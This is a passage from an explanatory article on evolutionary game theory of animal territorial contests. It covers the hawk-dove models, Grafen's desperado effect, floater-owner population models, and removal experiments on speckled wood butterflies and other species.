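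More detailed information has the opposite effect. Suppose challengers can learn how often an owner fought across many past encounters. They will respect any owner that fights often enough to make taking unprofitable, which in the example means at least four times in seven. Owners have no reason to fight more often than that, so they come to behave alike. Challengers then learn nothing useful by checking, so they stop. Owners no longer gain anything from their reputations, and eventually challengers take the resource without a fight.

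The model is awkward as an explanation for the rarity of "intruder wins" because its only evolutionarily stable strategy is to take as an intruder and yield as an owner, however much challengers can learn. Respect for owners persists as a range of population states rather than a single strategy. When nobody attacks, the share of owners ready to fight can drift, as reserve strategies do in waiting contests. Small departures from the range die out, but if too many owners would yield, intruders again gain by taking.

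The model also allows only owners to have a reputation. An intruder known never to back down could frighten owners into leaving, so this assumption itself favours owners. The model may suit human communities, where neighbours talk about who defended what, better than animals that meet as strangers.

### Learning whom to visit

When individuals can choose whom to approach, intruders may gain the advantage. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated populations of 20 to 2,000 individuals. In each round, every individual visited another and the two played a hawk-dove game. The host stood in for the owner and the visitor for the intruder, and individuals learned separately how to behave in each role. They were more likely to repeat choices that had brought higher payoffs, though they gradually forgot old payoffs and sometimes chose at random.

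When individuals visited one another at random and the payoffs favoured neither role, the two conventions emerged about equally often. When individuals could also learn whom to visit, the paradoxical convention emerged far more often. It remained common even when the payoffs moderately favoured hosts that defended their homes. The ownership convention emerged regularly only when the payoffs strongly favoured it.

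The process usually starts with a host that happens to give way. Visitors do well there, so they return and learn to escalate when visiting. In one of the simulated games, a host facing an aggressive visitor earns 0.2 by giving way and nothing by fighting, so it learns to keep giving way. On its own visits, it eventually finds another host that gives way, and it learns to escalate there. Both now follow the paradoxical convention, and the rest of the population soon learns it too.

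Foley and colleagues concluded that territorial behaviour is probably widespread because holding a territory has great value in itself, not because it is a convenient convention. Where few things are scarce, they expect a host-guest rule in which the host defers to the visitor, and they note that such rules are common among people. In the simulations, a small advantage for owners was not enough to establish ownership, which challenges the explanation based on small differences in value.

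The challenge is strongest where an owner loses little by giving way. A simulated host that defers to a visitor is still the host in the next round, but a real animal that gives way to an intruder may lose its home. Foley and colleagues assumed that an owner that concedes either keeps its territory or can find another without severe loss, and they acknowledged that severe scarcity could change the result. If territories are few and an animal cannot breed without one, an owner has much more reason to resist, but an intruder also has much more reason to attack.

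## When those without property have nothing to lose

The ownership convention is stable only if C is greater than V, and the calculations so far have mostly treated both as fixed. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) argued that both depend on how the rest of the population behaves. When everyone respects ownership, V rises and C falls, so the convention itself makes C less likely to exceed V.

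Payoffs measure expected offspring, so C is the number of expected offspring an animal gives up by losing a fight instead of retreating. C therefore cannot exceed the number a retreating animal still expects. In the running example, where V = 4 and C = 10, an intruder that retreats must expect at least 10 more offspring, and a winner at least 14, so the intruder is nearly as well off as an owner.

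Suppose instead that territories last for years, that nobody can breed without one, and that few are vacant. An owner whose neighbours respect its claim might expect 8 offspring. An intruder that retreats will breed only if it finds an empty territory, and might expect 1. V is then 7, and C is at most 1 even if every loser dies. An intruder that attacks wins half the time and averages 4 offspring, four times as many as if it retreats. Hawks therefore invade. As vacancies become rarer, C approaches zero, and the condition for the convention can no longer hold.

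Winning a territory is worth less in a population that ignores ownership than in one that respects it, because the winner is likely to lose the territory again soon. A contestant also has more to lose by risking its life, because if it survives a defeat, it has a reasonable chance of holding a territory later.

Grafen's conclusion depends on three conditions: territories last for some time, reproduction requires one, and vacant ones are rare. Small departures from these conditions make little difference, but some animals are far from meeting them. Male speckled wood butterflies hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A patch may be gone two hours later, new ones keep appearing, and some mating probably takes place elsewhere, so a male that gives way loses little. Male lions that defer to whichever male is already with a receptive female give up only one of many chances to mate. Grafen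 concluded that the convention can settle only disputes whose outcome does not matter greatly to the animals. Fatal fights, such as those among honeybee queens, are the extreme case of disputes whose outcome does matter greatly.

Under these conditions, a difference in strength does not prevent fights. In the example, an intruder leaves more offspring by attacking than by retreating whenever its chance of winning is above one in eight. A strong owner cannot deter such an intruder by displaying its strength, so it has to fight to keep its territory.

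### Rules that create permanent losers

The problem extends to any rule under which some individuals always lose. Grafen called a difference between contestants a divisive asymmetry if respecting it means that some individuals, from some point in their lives, will always lose. These individuals risk nothing by fighting, which makes the rule unstable. This instability is the desperado effect.

Adult size is divisive if animals stop growing at maturity and the smaller one always gives way, because the smallest adult will then lose every dispute for the rest of its life. If only winners reproduce, it does better to fight, however poor its chances. Age is not divisive when older animals win, because a young animal that gives way now will later be an elder itself, and dying in a fight would deprive it of those years. If younger animals won instead, age would be divisive, because an animal past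 its youth would gain nothing by waiting.

Whether a contestant has other opportunities matters when disputes are settled by comparing strength, as well as when they are settled by ownership. Knowing that its rival is stronger gives an animal a reason to withdraw only if it has other opportunities. A small male should leave a larger rival alone if it can expect other opportunities, but attack if it has none.

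In a later model, from *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016), restraint depends on how unequal the two sides' holdings are. The contestants are equally strong, but one already holds more than the other. A strategy of leaving the other's possessions alone but retaliating if attacked is stable when one side holds only moderately more, and breaks down when the ratio is large enough.

### What looks like respect

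Grafen suggested that observers seldom see intruders fight in earnest for lasting territories because most of the behavior recorded is searching. An animal looking for a vacancy has to provoke any owner into showing itself and then leave quickly. One that has decided to fight may first briefly attack several owners to find the weakest. Each of these visits looks like an owner driving off an intruder, so observers can easily miss the one serious fight at the end, which decides who holds the territory.

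It is also hard to explain by the ownership convention why the confrontations happen. If both animals know that the intruder will leave, the intruder gains nothing by coming. It must be hoping to find the territory empty or to learn how strong the owner is. Grafen therefore distinguished respect for ownership from respect for owners, who may keep their territories because they fight well. He expected the total cost of fighting over territories to be roughly proportional to the number of animals without a territory.

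### Births, deaths and vacancies

Grafen showed that the convention fails if vacancies are rare enough, but not how rare they must be. The answer depends partly on the fighting, because animals killed in fights no longer compete for territories. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, built a model that includes these deaths.

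The population consists of owners, which breed, and floaters, which have no territory and search for one. Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time, which starts as a floater. When an owner dies of causes other than fighting, the nearest floater takes over at once. Each floater also inspects k occupied territories per unit of time and meets each owner. Owners defend with probability x, and floaters attack with probability y. If only one of the two is aggressive, it gets the territory. If neither is, one of them gets it at random. If both are, they fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser dies with probability d.

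Let m_owner and m_floater be the death rates from all causes except fighting, and let n be the number of floaters per territory. An owner receives nk visits per unit of time. A visit leads to a fight with probability xy, and the owner loses half the fights. The total death rates are therefore

- for owners, m_owner + xynkd/2
- for floaters, m_floater + xykd/2.

The number of floaters settles where births equal deaths, at

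n = (1 − m_owner)/(m_floater + xykd)

More fighting means fewer floaters, and so a shorter wait for a vacancy. Vacancies appear at rate m_owner per territory, and n floaters share them, so each floater gets one at rate m_owner/n.

When owners always defend, a floater does better to attack if this rate is below m_floater/d and to wait if it is above. If both groups have a death rate of 0.5, there are ten inspections per unit of time, and fights kill half the losers, the threshold is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

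| Encounters in which floaters attack | Floaters per territory | Vacancies per floater per unit of time | Better choice for a floater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.5 | Attack |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.0 | Either |
| 100% | 0.09 | 5.5 | Wait |

As Grafen argued, if no floaters attack, there are so many of them that one that waits has almost no chance of finding a vacancy. Waiting works better if they all attack, because so many die that a patient floater soon finds a vacancy. The population settles where floaters attack in 10% of encounters.

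### Four stable outcomes

Kokko and colleagues found four outcomes that can be evolutionarily stable, depending on the death rates and the other fixed quantities. In each, owners either always defend or never do. A population in which nobody is aggressive is never stable.

| Outcome | Owners | Floaters | Favoured when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full respect | Always defend | Never attack | Owners often die of other causes and fights are deadly |
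| Partial respect | Always defend | Sometimes attack | Conditions lie between those for full respect and no respect |
| No respect | Always defend | Always attack | Floaters die quickly, owners live long, floaters reach few territories, and fights are seldom deadly |
| Paradoxical | Always leave | Always attack | Owners die quickly, floaters live long, floaters reach many territories, and fights are deadly |

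Full respect is stable only if m_owner > 1/(1 + d), where d is the fraction of losers that die. When nobody fights, each territory produces one newborn and m_owner vacancies per unit of time, so m_owner is also the fraction of newborns that ever get a territory. Even if every loser dies (d = 1), more than half of all newborns must eventually become owners by waiting. If one loser in ten dies, the threshold rises to about 91%. The model therefore supports Grafen's claim that animals will not fully respect ownership of scarce, lasting territories.

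If that condition fails, the stable frequency of attack is

y = m_floater × [1 − (1 + d) × m_owner] / (d² × k × m_owner)

If the result is 1 or more, floaters always attack. In the example, lowering a loser's risk of death from 50% to 10% raises the result from 0.1 to 4.5, so floaters no longer respect ownership.

In the example, partial respect for ownership means that 90% of encounters end peacefully, yet a quarter of all deaths in the population still happen in fights, compared with 45% if every floater attacked. The equations imply that this share of deaths, 1 − (1 + d) × m_owner, does not depend on how many territories a floater inspects. If floaters made twenty inspections instead of ten, they would attack in only 5% of them, but just as many animals would die fighting. A high proportion of peaceful encounters is therefore poor evidence that a convention has prevented most deaths from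 fighting.

### Where a population without respect ends up

The paradoxical outcome is stable whenever full or partial respect is stable, so the result depends on where a population starts, even with births and deaths in the model. Kokko and colleagues treated a population in which owners and floaters always fight as the most likely ancestor. They followed evolution from that start under 1,000 random sets of conditions. Death rates and the chance of dying in a lost fight varied between 0 and 1, with up to ten inspections per unit of time.

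Full or partial respect evolved in 592 cases, continued fighting in 398, and the paradoxical outcome in 10. In those 10 cases, floaters hardly ever died of causes other than fighting, while owners died of them on average 44 times as fast, which is implausible if a territory is worth having. These proportions don't predict how often each outcome occurs in real species, because real death rates aren't spread evenly between 0 and 1. They do show that a population starting from universal fighting seldom reaches the paradoxical outcome, even when owners and floaters are equally strong and the territory is worth the same to both.

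The reply to Grafen has the same basis. A desperate floater gains a great deal by winning a territory, but an owner that lost it would become a floater and be just as desperate. Desperation therefore raises the stakes for both sides and cannot by itself explain why one should be more aggressive. Grafen had noted that the same conditions for fighting apply to owners. When every floater attacks and every owner defends, the two face the same choice, and fighting stops being worthwhile for both at the same point.

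Deaths among floaters break this symmetry. As floaters become more aggressive, more of them die, so the survivors find vacancies sooner and attacking becomes less attractive. Aggression among owners instead reinforces itself. If more owners defend, the resulting fights reduce the number of floaters, so challenges become rarer and each territory is more worth defending.

In 1995, Ilan Eshel and Emilia Sansone also recognised that frequent challenges lower the value of a territory. But they argued that fights make owners and intruders swap roles in a way that keeps those roles arbitrary, so paradoxical rules, under which owners yield to intruders, can prevail. Kokko and colleagues replied that this does not hold when the numbers of floaters and vacancies can change with the population's behaviour.

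Kokko and colleagues agree with Grafen that full respect for ownership should fail when vacancies are rare and territories last. Grafen inferred that owners who keep such territories must be better fighters, but in the model of Kokko and colleagues, partial respect can evolve among equally good fighters. Partial respect also explains why intruders come at all, because some of them intend to fight.

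Kokko and colleagues then let some animals be born stronger than others, though each still knew only whether it was an owner or a floater. Strong animals accumulated as owners because they won more fights. In one example, half of newborns were strong and the stronger animal always won. There, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of floaters, and floaters attacked in about 23% of encounters, down from about 40% when all animals were equally strong. In most conditions, the difference in strength changed the amount of respect but not the kind of outcome. The strongest effect they describe was a shift from no respect to partial respect, with floaters still attacking 78% of the time.

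### Other routes to partial respect

The partial respect that arises when the same two animals keep meeting does not depend on deaths. Suppose some members of a population are hawks and the rest follow the ownership convention. When a hawk intrudes on a follower, they fight. If the hawk loses, it attacks again at each later meeting until it wins and becomes the owner. The follower then leaves it alone, so the fighting stops.

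If each meeting has a 90% chance of leading to another, such a pair meets ten times on average but fights in fewer than two of those meetings. In a population of half hawks and half followers, ownership would go unchallenged in about 70% of all encounters, although only half the animals respect it. Observers who judged respect by how often owners went unchallenged would overestimate how many animals followed the convention.

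Argasinski and Rudnicki (2019), in *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state*, also modelled births and deaths but explained vacancies differently. In their model, intruders inspect nest sites at random, settle in empty ones, and play a hawk-dove game with the owners of occupied ones. Each individual inherits one of four strategies (hawk, dove, the ownership convention or the paradoxical convention), which affects how often it holds a nest.

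In simulations, both conventions can be stable. When only these two compete, whichever has more than half the population takes over. When some hawks or doves are also present, the ownership convention can take over from a share below half, which gives owners an advantage they don't have in the two-player game.

Under some conditions the ownership convention is not stable on its own, and a small fraction of hawks persists alongside it. This happened in a simulation with 10,000 nest sites, in which owners bred quickly, intruders died twenty times as fast as owners from causes other than fighting, and each animal in a fight had a 40% chance of surviving it. This resembles partial respect, except that a few individuals challenge every owner they meet and the rest challenge none.

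Another simulation, with only hawks and doves, qualifies Grafen's condition that vacancies must be rare. Births were few, and hawks almost never survived fights with each other. Many intruders also died while searching for a nest site, which kept the population smaller than the number of sites. An intruder's prospects therefore depend on how quickly it can reach a vacancy. Even when vacancies are common, an intruder that has not found one may have almost as little to lose as if there were none.

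## Why residents win: arbitrary rule, higher value or greater strength

Owners win most contests over territories, and there are three main explanations. Animals may follow an arbitrary rule that the owner wins. Owners may have more to lose than intruders have to gain, and so persist for longer. Or owners may be stronger, because strong animals acquire territories and keep them. Watching owners drive off intruders is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

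A removal experiment can help separate these explanations by setting up a contest in which they predict different winners. The experimenter captures an owner, waits for another animal to take over the territory, and then releases the original owner, which is as strong as before but no longer has possession. The newcomer has by then had some time to learn what the territory is worth.

| Explanation | Newcomer has held the territory for minutes | Newcomer has held it for days |
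|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary rule | Newcomer wins at once | Newcomer wins at once |
| Higher value | Original owner usually wins | Newcomer wins more often, after a longer fight |
| Greater strength | Original owner usually wins | Original owner usually wins |

The prediction for strength assumes that newcomers come from the animals without territories, which are weaker on average. The prediction for the arbitrary rule assumes that the original owner accepts its new role as intruder. If both animals consider themselves the owner and follow the rule, both will fight.

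Captivity complicates the test, since a captured animal may lose because it is cold or hungry. The original owner has also usually spent more time in a cage when the newcomer has held the territory for longer.

### The speckled wood butterfly

The best-known removal experiment began as a summer project. Sridhar (2018) interviewed Nick Davies about the study four decades later in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. In 1976 Davies had just finished a doctorate on birds at Oxford and was living in Wytham Woods, where he noticed male speckled wood butterflies making short spiral flights in patches of sunlight. Each male perched in a sunspot on the forest floor, followed it as the sun moved, and flew up to inspect whatever passed. If the visitor was another male, the two circled each other for a few seconds and the visitor left.

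Davies first checked that the visitors wanted the sunspots. Whenever he netted an owner, a male from the canopy took its place. When he then released the original owner, the newcomer always won, even if it had held the sunspot for only a few minutes and the original owner had held it for hours.

This astonished Davies, whose work on pied wagtails had led him to expect that a newcomer would be easy to evict until it had learned its way around the territory. To test whether netting had harmed the butterflies, he also released some owners into empty sunspots, where they soon settled again. This control showed that netted males could still fly and still wanted a sunspot, but not that they were fit to win a contest.

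Davies published the study in 1978 with the subtitle "the resident always wins", and theorists used it as an example of a dispute settled by role alone. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, reported the opposite outcome. In 17 cases, an owner that had not been netted left its sunspot for a few minutes, a newcomer landed there, and the owner came back and regained it. These cases refute the claim that the current occupant always wins, even if newcomers often won at other times.

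Wickman and Wiklund also filmed the flights, which lasted 50 and 85 seconds on average on the first two days of activity but only 10 seconds after a week. The decline was most closely related to the progress of the season, but also to rising temperatures and the number of males. Wickman and Wiklund suggested that sunspots matter most as meeting places when the weather is cool. Davies had worked in July and August of an exceptionally hot summer, when a sunspot may have been worth little effort.

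In 1998 A. D. Stutt and P. Willmer proposed that the hotter male wins. Butterflies warm up by basking, so holding a sunspot could help a male fly better. A male taken from the sun and kept in a net could cool down, which might explain why Davies's captured owners lost. Davies had not considered temperature at the time because the canopy males were in warm sunshine too.

In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) tested whether an arbitrary rule or body temperature explains why residents win, using two populations of speckled wood butterflies that differed in their physical traits. They rejected both explanations. Their results suggested that naturally aggressive males accumulate as owners, and that each win then makes another more likely. They concluded that truly arbitrary settlement "may be rare or non-existent in the wild". Males in their experiments always began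 to fight as soon as they met, as Kokko and colleagues point out, whereas intruders that followed the ownership convention would have left.

### What a sunspot is worth

If sunspots attract females, a male's experience in one could change how hard he fights. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, measured whether owning a sunspot helps a male mate. They released two males into a large outdoor cage with one big sunspot and several small ones, waited until one male controlled the big sunspot, and then added a virgin female. The owner mated in 82 of 127 trials and the other male in the remaining 45.

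Females rejected owners and losers about equally often, so the owners' advantage came from the location rather than from female preference. When a male discovered the female as she flew through the big sunspot, the owner mated with her in 48 of 54 cases. When the discovery happened elsewhere, the owner mated in 14 cases and the loser in 17. A sunspot nearly doubled a male's chance of mating, but a male without one still had a reasonable chance. Bergman and colleagues thought this might explain why losers do not fight to the death, since Grafen's desperado effect predicts such fights only among animals with no other prospects.

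Neither weight nor age predicted which male would take the sunspot. But once the two had fought at least three times and one had become dominant, the order never reversed during the trial. Something other than size therefore made one male consistently more persistent.

Martin Bergman, Martin Olofsson and Christer Wiklund reported in 2010 that changing a male's experience could reverse the order. Bug Blog's *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* (2011) describes the experiment. They again let two males compete for the large sunspot, then removed the winner and left the loser in the cage for 30 minutes. Thirty losers repeatedly met a female and 30 were alone. When the winner returned, half of the losers that had met a female beat it, after longer and more intense fights. Most of those that had been alone quickly lost again.

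Strength alone cannot explain the difference, since each rematch involved the same two males as before and the two groups differed only in whether the loser had met a female. The arbitrary rule cannot explain it either, because a male that had been alone with the sunspot for half an hour should have won as its owner, just as Davies's newcomers had after a few minutes. The remaining explanation is that a male values a place more after meeting females there, because he has reason to expect more of them. Leimar and McNamara note that the result broadly fits a war of attrition in which the value of winning varies between contestants.

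In *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, Kaiser, Merckx and Van Dyck (2019) measured the boldness, activity and exploration of 106 laboratory-reared males with no contest experience, then let them compete in pairs for a sunspot. More active and exploratory males were more likely to win. Boldness, age and body shape had no clear effect.

Kaiser and colleagues thought this agreed with Kemp and Wiklund's idea that a male's own behavioural tendencies settle contests. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because when they tested the same males twice, scores for both activity and exploration were barely correlated between tests. The winners may therefore have been males in good condition that day rather than males with a lasting aggressive character.

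Kaiser and colleagues had put a small red or green mark on each male's wing to tell the two apart, and unexpectedly, the red-marked males won more often. The researchers could not explain this, because speckled woods lack receptors for red light. Davies, who had marked his butterflies in several colours, told Sridhar that he should have checked whether the colours affected how the males did.

By then Davies had changed his mind about the main result. He said that he had been "too quick to jump on arbitrary asymmetry", and that ownership usually goes with some real difference in fighting ability. He still believed that the contests he saw were over within seconds, and he thought this was because sunspots were easy to come by. They fell vacant so often that most of the canopy males eventually got one. This explanation matches Grafen's view that a convention can settle only disputes that matter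 little to the animals.

The low value of sunspots explains why the contests were short, but not why the newcomer won all of them, since either male could have left first. In 1978, Davies suggested that males relied on which of them had occupied the sunspot most recently, because their territories move with the sun and they cannot build up knowledge of a place. His captured owners may also have been less fit to fight, for reasons that his control could not detect. The retests show that speckled woods do not generally follow the rule, but they do not settle what happened in Wytham Woods in 1976.

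### Rivals or mistaken suitors?

All these interpretations assume that the males are fighting. Butterflies have no teeth, claws or horns, and in most species two males circle and chase without touching. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, argued that the usual contest models therefore do not apply. In those models, a contestant can harm an opponent that does not respond, and it knows that the opponent is a rival. A male butterfly that chases another spends its own energy and time, and the other male could ignore it.

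Takeuchi's alternative is the erroneous courtship hypothesis. A male cannot reliably tell the sex of a butterfly in flight, so it chases any that might be a receptive female. When two males meet, each therefore chases the other. As the flight goes on without a mating, each has less reason to believe that it is following a female, and the first to lose interest leaves. The other keeps the territory without either having to fight for it.

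The hypothesis can explain why owners tend to win. Chasing is risky because the other animal might be a predator. A male that has spent longer in a place without being attacked has more evidence that the place is safe, so he chases for longer. In the hairstreak *Chrysozephyrus smaragdinus*, males that had held a territory longer did chase for longer and tended to win, regardless of their physical condition.

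Takeuchi and Muramatsu (2026), in *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, extended the idea to nearly all butterfly interactions. They propose that a butterfly classifies other animals only by how much they resemble a mate and how much they resemble a danger. They call this the Partner-Hazard Space. The earlier hypothesis assumed that males chase all flying objects equally, but the new version allows some to be more attractive than others.

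Takeuchi and Muramatsu's evidence comes from experiments in which researchers showed male butterflies specimens of both sexes. In the small blue butterfly *Pseudozizeeria maha*, males tried to copulate with all 24 live females, but also with 4 of 20 live males. In the swallowtail *Papilio machaon*, they tried with one of ten females and one of ten males. Takeuchi and Muramatsu argue that the first result doesn't prove males can usually tell the sexes apart, because a male that prefers bright females to dull ones also responds unequally, and nobody concludes that it sees the dull ones as rivals. They add that males of species without territories also chase each other, even though those males have nothing to fight over.

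Pinto and Peixoto treat an advantage for owners as a sign that an interaction is a contest rather than mating behaviour. Takeuchi and Muramatsu answer that an owner's greater confidence in the safety of its site would produce the same advantage.

The 2010 experiment with females cannot distinguish between the two views, because a male that has just met several females may fight harder for the place or may be more likely to take the next butterfly for another female. Takeuchi and Muramatsu suggest a more direct test: presenting a motionless male specimen to two males in the middle of a chase. If the chase is courtship, those males should try to copulate with the specimen more often than males that have not been chasing. A male that actively kept other males away from its mate would count against their theory, because it would have to recognise them as rivals.

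If Takeuchi is right, butterflies are poor subjects for testing theories of contests, and speckled wood contests were never evidence for or against a convention. The hypothesis does not apply to animals that wrestle, bite or push each other out of burrows.

### Owners with more to lose

In 1982 John Krebs published an experiment on great tits, which Davies described to Sridhar. Krebs removed territory owners and let newcomers stay for different lengths of time before releasing the original owners. The longer a newcomer had held the territory, the harder it was to evict. Davies had expected to see this result in his butterflies.

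An arbitrary rule would give a newcomer the full rights of an owner from the start, and differences in strength would favour the original owner however long it had been away. A gradual change suggests that the territory became more valuable to the newcomer as it learned about the place. A butterfly has much less to learn about a sunspot that drifts across the forest floor.

Value also depends on need, and need can favour either side. *Asymmetric contests over resources for survival and migration* describes a field experiment in which bluethroats, which are small songbirds, were given unlimited food at two sites. At the first, where the birds moulted before migration, lean birds won more encounters than fat ones, probably because they were hungrier. At the second, a stopover during migration, larger birds won and fat reserves made no difference. Arriving first had no effect at either site.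 The same species can thus settle disputes by need in one place and by size in another, so findings from one site may not apply to the whole species.

The hawk-dove examples used invented payoffs, V = 4 and C = 10, but in 1988 Peter Hammerstein and Susan Riechert estimated payoffs for a real animal, the funnel-web spider *Agelenopsis aperta*. They studied two populations, each adapted to its own habitat, and estimated how winning and losing affected a spider's prospects. From these estimates they worked out which strategies would be evolutionarily stable in each place, then compared the predictions with the spiders' behaviour. Kokko and colleagues cite the study as evidence that differences in payoffs correspond to differences in how individuals behave. They also list it among the cases in which owners win only when the two contestants are close in size.

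### Owners that are stronger

Strong animals can end up owning most territories even if no animal respects ownership. Suppose every intruder attacks, the stronger animal always wins, and intruders come one after another from a large population. Once nine animals have competed for a territory, its owner is the strongest of the nine. The next intruder wins only if it is the strongest of all ten, which has a one in ten chance. An observer would therefore see owners win 90% of such contests, even though every intruder fights.

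Contestants could then use ownership as information about strength. In the example from Kokko and colleagues, where 94% of owners and 48% of floaters are strong, a strong owner faces a weak floater in 49% of random encounters, and a weak owner faces a strong floater in only 3%. Owners would win 73% of fights, so a floater that knew only that its opponent was the owner would have reason to be cautious.

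Olof Leimar and Magnus Enquist worked out the consequences in 1984 with a version of the sequential assessment game, in which contestants take repeated, imperfect samples of their relative strength and quit when their estimate is low enough. Because owners tend to be strong, an intruder starts with a low estimate of its chances and leaves after a few unfavourable samples. An owner starts with a higher estimate and needs more evidence before it gives up. If it also values the territory more than the intruder does, it will stay even when its estimate is low. Ownership matters most between well-matched opponents, because a large difference in strength soon shows up in the samples.

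This makes a pure convention very hard to demonstrate. If a researcher pairs animals of equal size and the owner still wins, the reason may be that the animals evolved where owners are usually stronger and so treat ownership as a sign of strength. The owner's advantage would then depend on a difference in strength that exists in the wild but not in the experiment.

Winning can also make an animal more successful without making it stronger. According to *The effect of brief or prolonged bouts of winning or losing*, winners tend to be more aggressive in later fights and losers less willing to escalate, even when the animals do not differ in fighting ability or motivation. One lucky win could therefore lead to more wins. In a removal experiment, the original owner returns having won fights before, while the newcomer may have taken the empty territory without winning a fight.

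Possession sometimes gives the resident a direct advantage in fighting. An animal inside a burrow is better placed to fight than one trying to get in, and researchers have found this advantage in gobies, crayfish and fiddler crabs. In such species, a newcomer would gain the advantage as soon as it entered the burrow of a removed resident, so a removal experiment would give the result expected from an arbitrary rule.

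Researchers often cannot identify what makes a contestant stronger. In Takeuchi's review, owners were larger than intruders in seven species of butterfly, smaller in one, and no different in several others. Owners were older in some species and younger in others. Kemp's *Contest behavior in territorial male butterflies* (2000) reports that residents won 99% of contests in the common eggfly. Winners were older than losers, and contests lasted longer when the two were close in age, but size had no apparent effect. The study could not determine whether older males were better fighters or fought harder because they had less time left to mate.

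### What a hundred studies can show

Kokko and colleagues tabulated 99 results from studies that had examined both ownership and strength, in animals from sea urchins to elephant seals.

| Factors that affected who won | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Both ownership and strength | 59 |
| Ownership only | 19 |
| Strength only | 20 |
| Neither | 1 |

Ownership and strength mattered about equally often. In 14 of the 59 results where both had an effect, owners had an advantage only if the contestants were similar in size, much as Leimar and Enquist's model predicts. The effect of ownership was reversed only in the goldeye, a freshwater fish, in which captive intruders beat owners.

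These figures count findings and do not measure how large the effects were. According to Kokko and colleagues, most studies that compared the two factors concluded that strength was more important. The 19 results for ownership alone may not all reflect a convention. In great tits and pied flycatchers, for example, owners may have valued the territory more than intruders did. In other cases, the researchers may have measured size when something else, such as aggressiveness, determined who won.

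Kokko and colleagues identified a more basic problem. The models predict motivation, meaning whether an animal will attack or retreat, but most field and laboratory studies record only who wins. In the example where owners win 90% of contests, the outcomes suggest that intruders strongly respect ownership, although none of them do.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of studying only fights, which misses any intruders that respect owners and leave without fighting. In a study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish, G. F. Turner excluded encounters in which the intruder retreated without fighting, which were 95% of the total. The remaining 5% involved only intruders that had not respected the owner.

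Kokko and colleagues recommend testing contestants across a range of differences in strength and estimating how often the intruder would win if the two were equally strong. If ownership has no effect, the intruder should win half the time, and any shortfall measures the owner's advantage. They also recommend recording who starts the fight, since a weak owner may attack readily and still lose.

In *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012) studied contests between tawny dragons, an Australian lizard, varying which lizard was the resident and which was larger. Residency was the best predictor of who started a fight, whereas size, residency and having started the fight all influenced who won. In several species of crayfish and fish, owners also attack more often than intruders, whatever their size. Ownership therefore seems to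 affect an animal's willingness to fight as well as its success, though an animal that values its territory more would also be quicker to attack.

Most researchers take the frequent differences between owners and intruders as evidence against conventions. Kokko and colleagues think this conclusion is too strong. In their model, respect for ownership evolved even between equals, so finding that owners are stronger does not show that strength came first. But they accept that Kemp and Wiklund's speckled wood butterflies do not fit a convention, and classify them as a population with no respect for ownership, in which strong males have become the owners.

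Leimar and McNamara reviewed the same question in 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion. They regard the speckled wood as a case in which a prediction of game theory seemed to succeed and then failed, and they think that owners usually win because they are stronger or place a higher value on winning. The retests and Krebs's results with great tits support their view. Kokko and colleagues address how respect for ownership could have begun, and experiments on living animals can provide little evidence about that.

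### Cases that still look like conventions

In the dragonfly *Macrothemis imitans*, residents won every dispute. *Do morphological and physiological characteristics of males of the dragonfly Macrothemis imitans* reports that no measured feature of a male's body or physiology predicted whether it would be a resident. Males sometimes collide in these fights and could be injured, so one might expect body size to matter. But the researchers removed residents soon after the day's activity began, perhaps before the best fighters had taken over the territories. They also could not rule out differences in experience or aggressiveness, which is the explanation Kemp and Wiklund gave for the speckled wood butterfly.

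In hummingbirds, whether the resident wins depends heavily on what counts as winning. Mendiola-Islas, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Residency in white-eared hummingbirds (Hylocharis leucotis)*, watched 20 males defend patches of flowers in a Mexican forest. They recorded 197 intrusions in 160 hours, and no owner lost its territory, so the resident always won if winning means keeping the territory.

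Intruders from two larger species nevertheless usually went on feeding or perching when the owner tried to chase them off. Owners were better at keeping members of their own species away from the flowers, especially in small territories, where intruders may have been easier to spot. The larger species normally move between scattered flowers and do not hold territories in winter, so they had little reason to evict the owners. When no intruder wants to take over a territory, the owner's keeping it is not evidence of a convention.

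The clearest example of an arbitrary rule is one that laboratory mice learned. In *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*, Choe, Byun and colleagues (2017) trained mice in a maze with a starting area in the middle and a reward zone at each end, where the reward was electrical stimulation of a part of the brain involved in pleasure. When two mice then entered the starting area together, a light came on at one end, chosen at random. The first mouse to reach that end received up to five seconds of stimulation, which stopped at once if the other mouse came in too.

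At first the mice competed for both ends of the maze. Over 20 daily sessions, many pairs divided the maze between them. One mouse took the reward when the left end lit up, the other took it when the right end did, and each stayed out of the other's zone. Of the 38 mice, 23 followed this rule more often than expected by chance. Both mice did so in 8 of the 19 pairs, and neither did in 4 pairs. Pairs that followed the rule more closely obtained more stimulation in total and shared it more equally.

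A further experiment showed that the arrangement depended on the penalty for intruding. In the original version, a mouse that entered the reward zone late gained nothing and ended its partner's reward. When the second mouse's arrival no longer stopped the stimulation, the two mice usually ended up in the zone together.

The rule is arbitrary because either mouse could have taken either end, and the random light gave both about the same number of turns. Choe and colleagues compare it to the ownership convention, though each mouse respected a fixed division of the maze rather than whoever had arrived first. The rule also arose within a pair over a few weeks, whereas Maynard Smith and Parker's convention spreads through a population by natural selection.

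The mice also had little to gain by fighting, because a mouse that let its partner have one reward could expect another chance within a minute or so and risked no injury by waiting. Choe and colleagues ran a similar test on five pairs of hungry mice, with food pellets as the reward. Aggression occurred in 57% of those sessions, compared with 8% when the reward was brain stimulation, and some dominant mice attacked their partners for taking a pellet and obtained more of the food. Because only the mice in the food test had been kept hungry, the comparison cannot show whether the hunger or the kind of reward made them fight.

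## What happens when both sides think they are the owner

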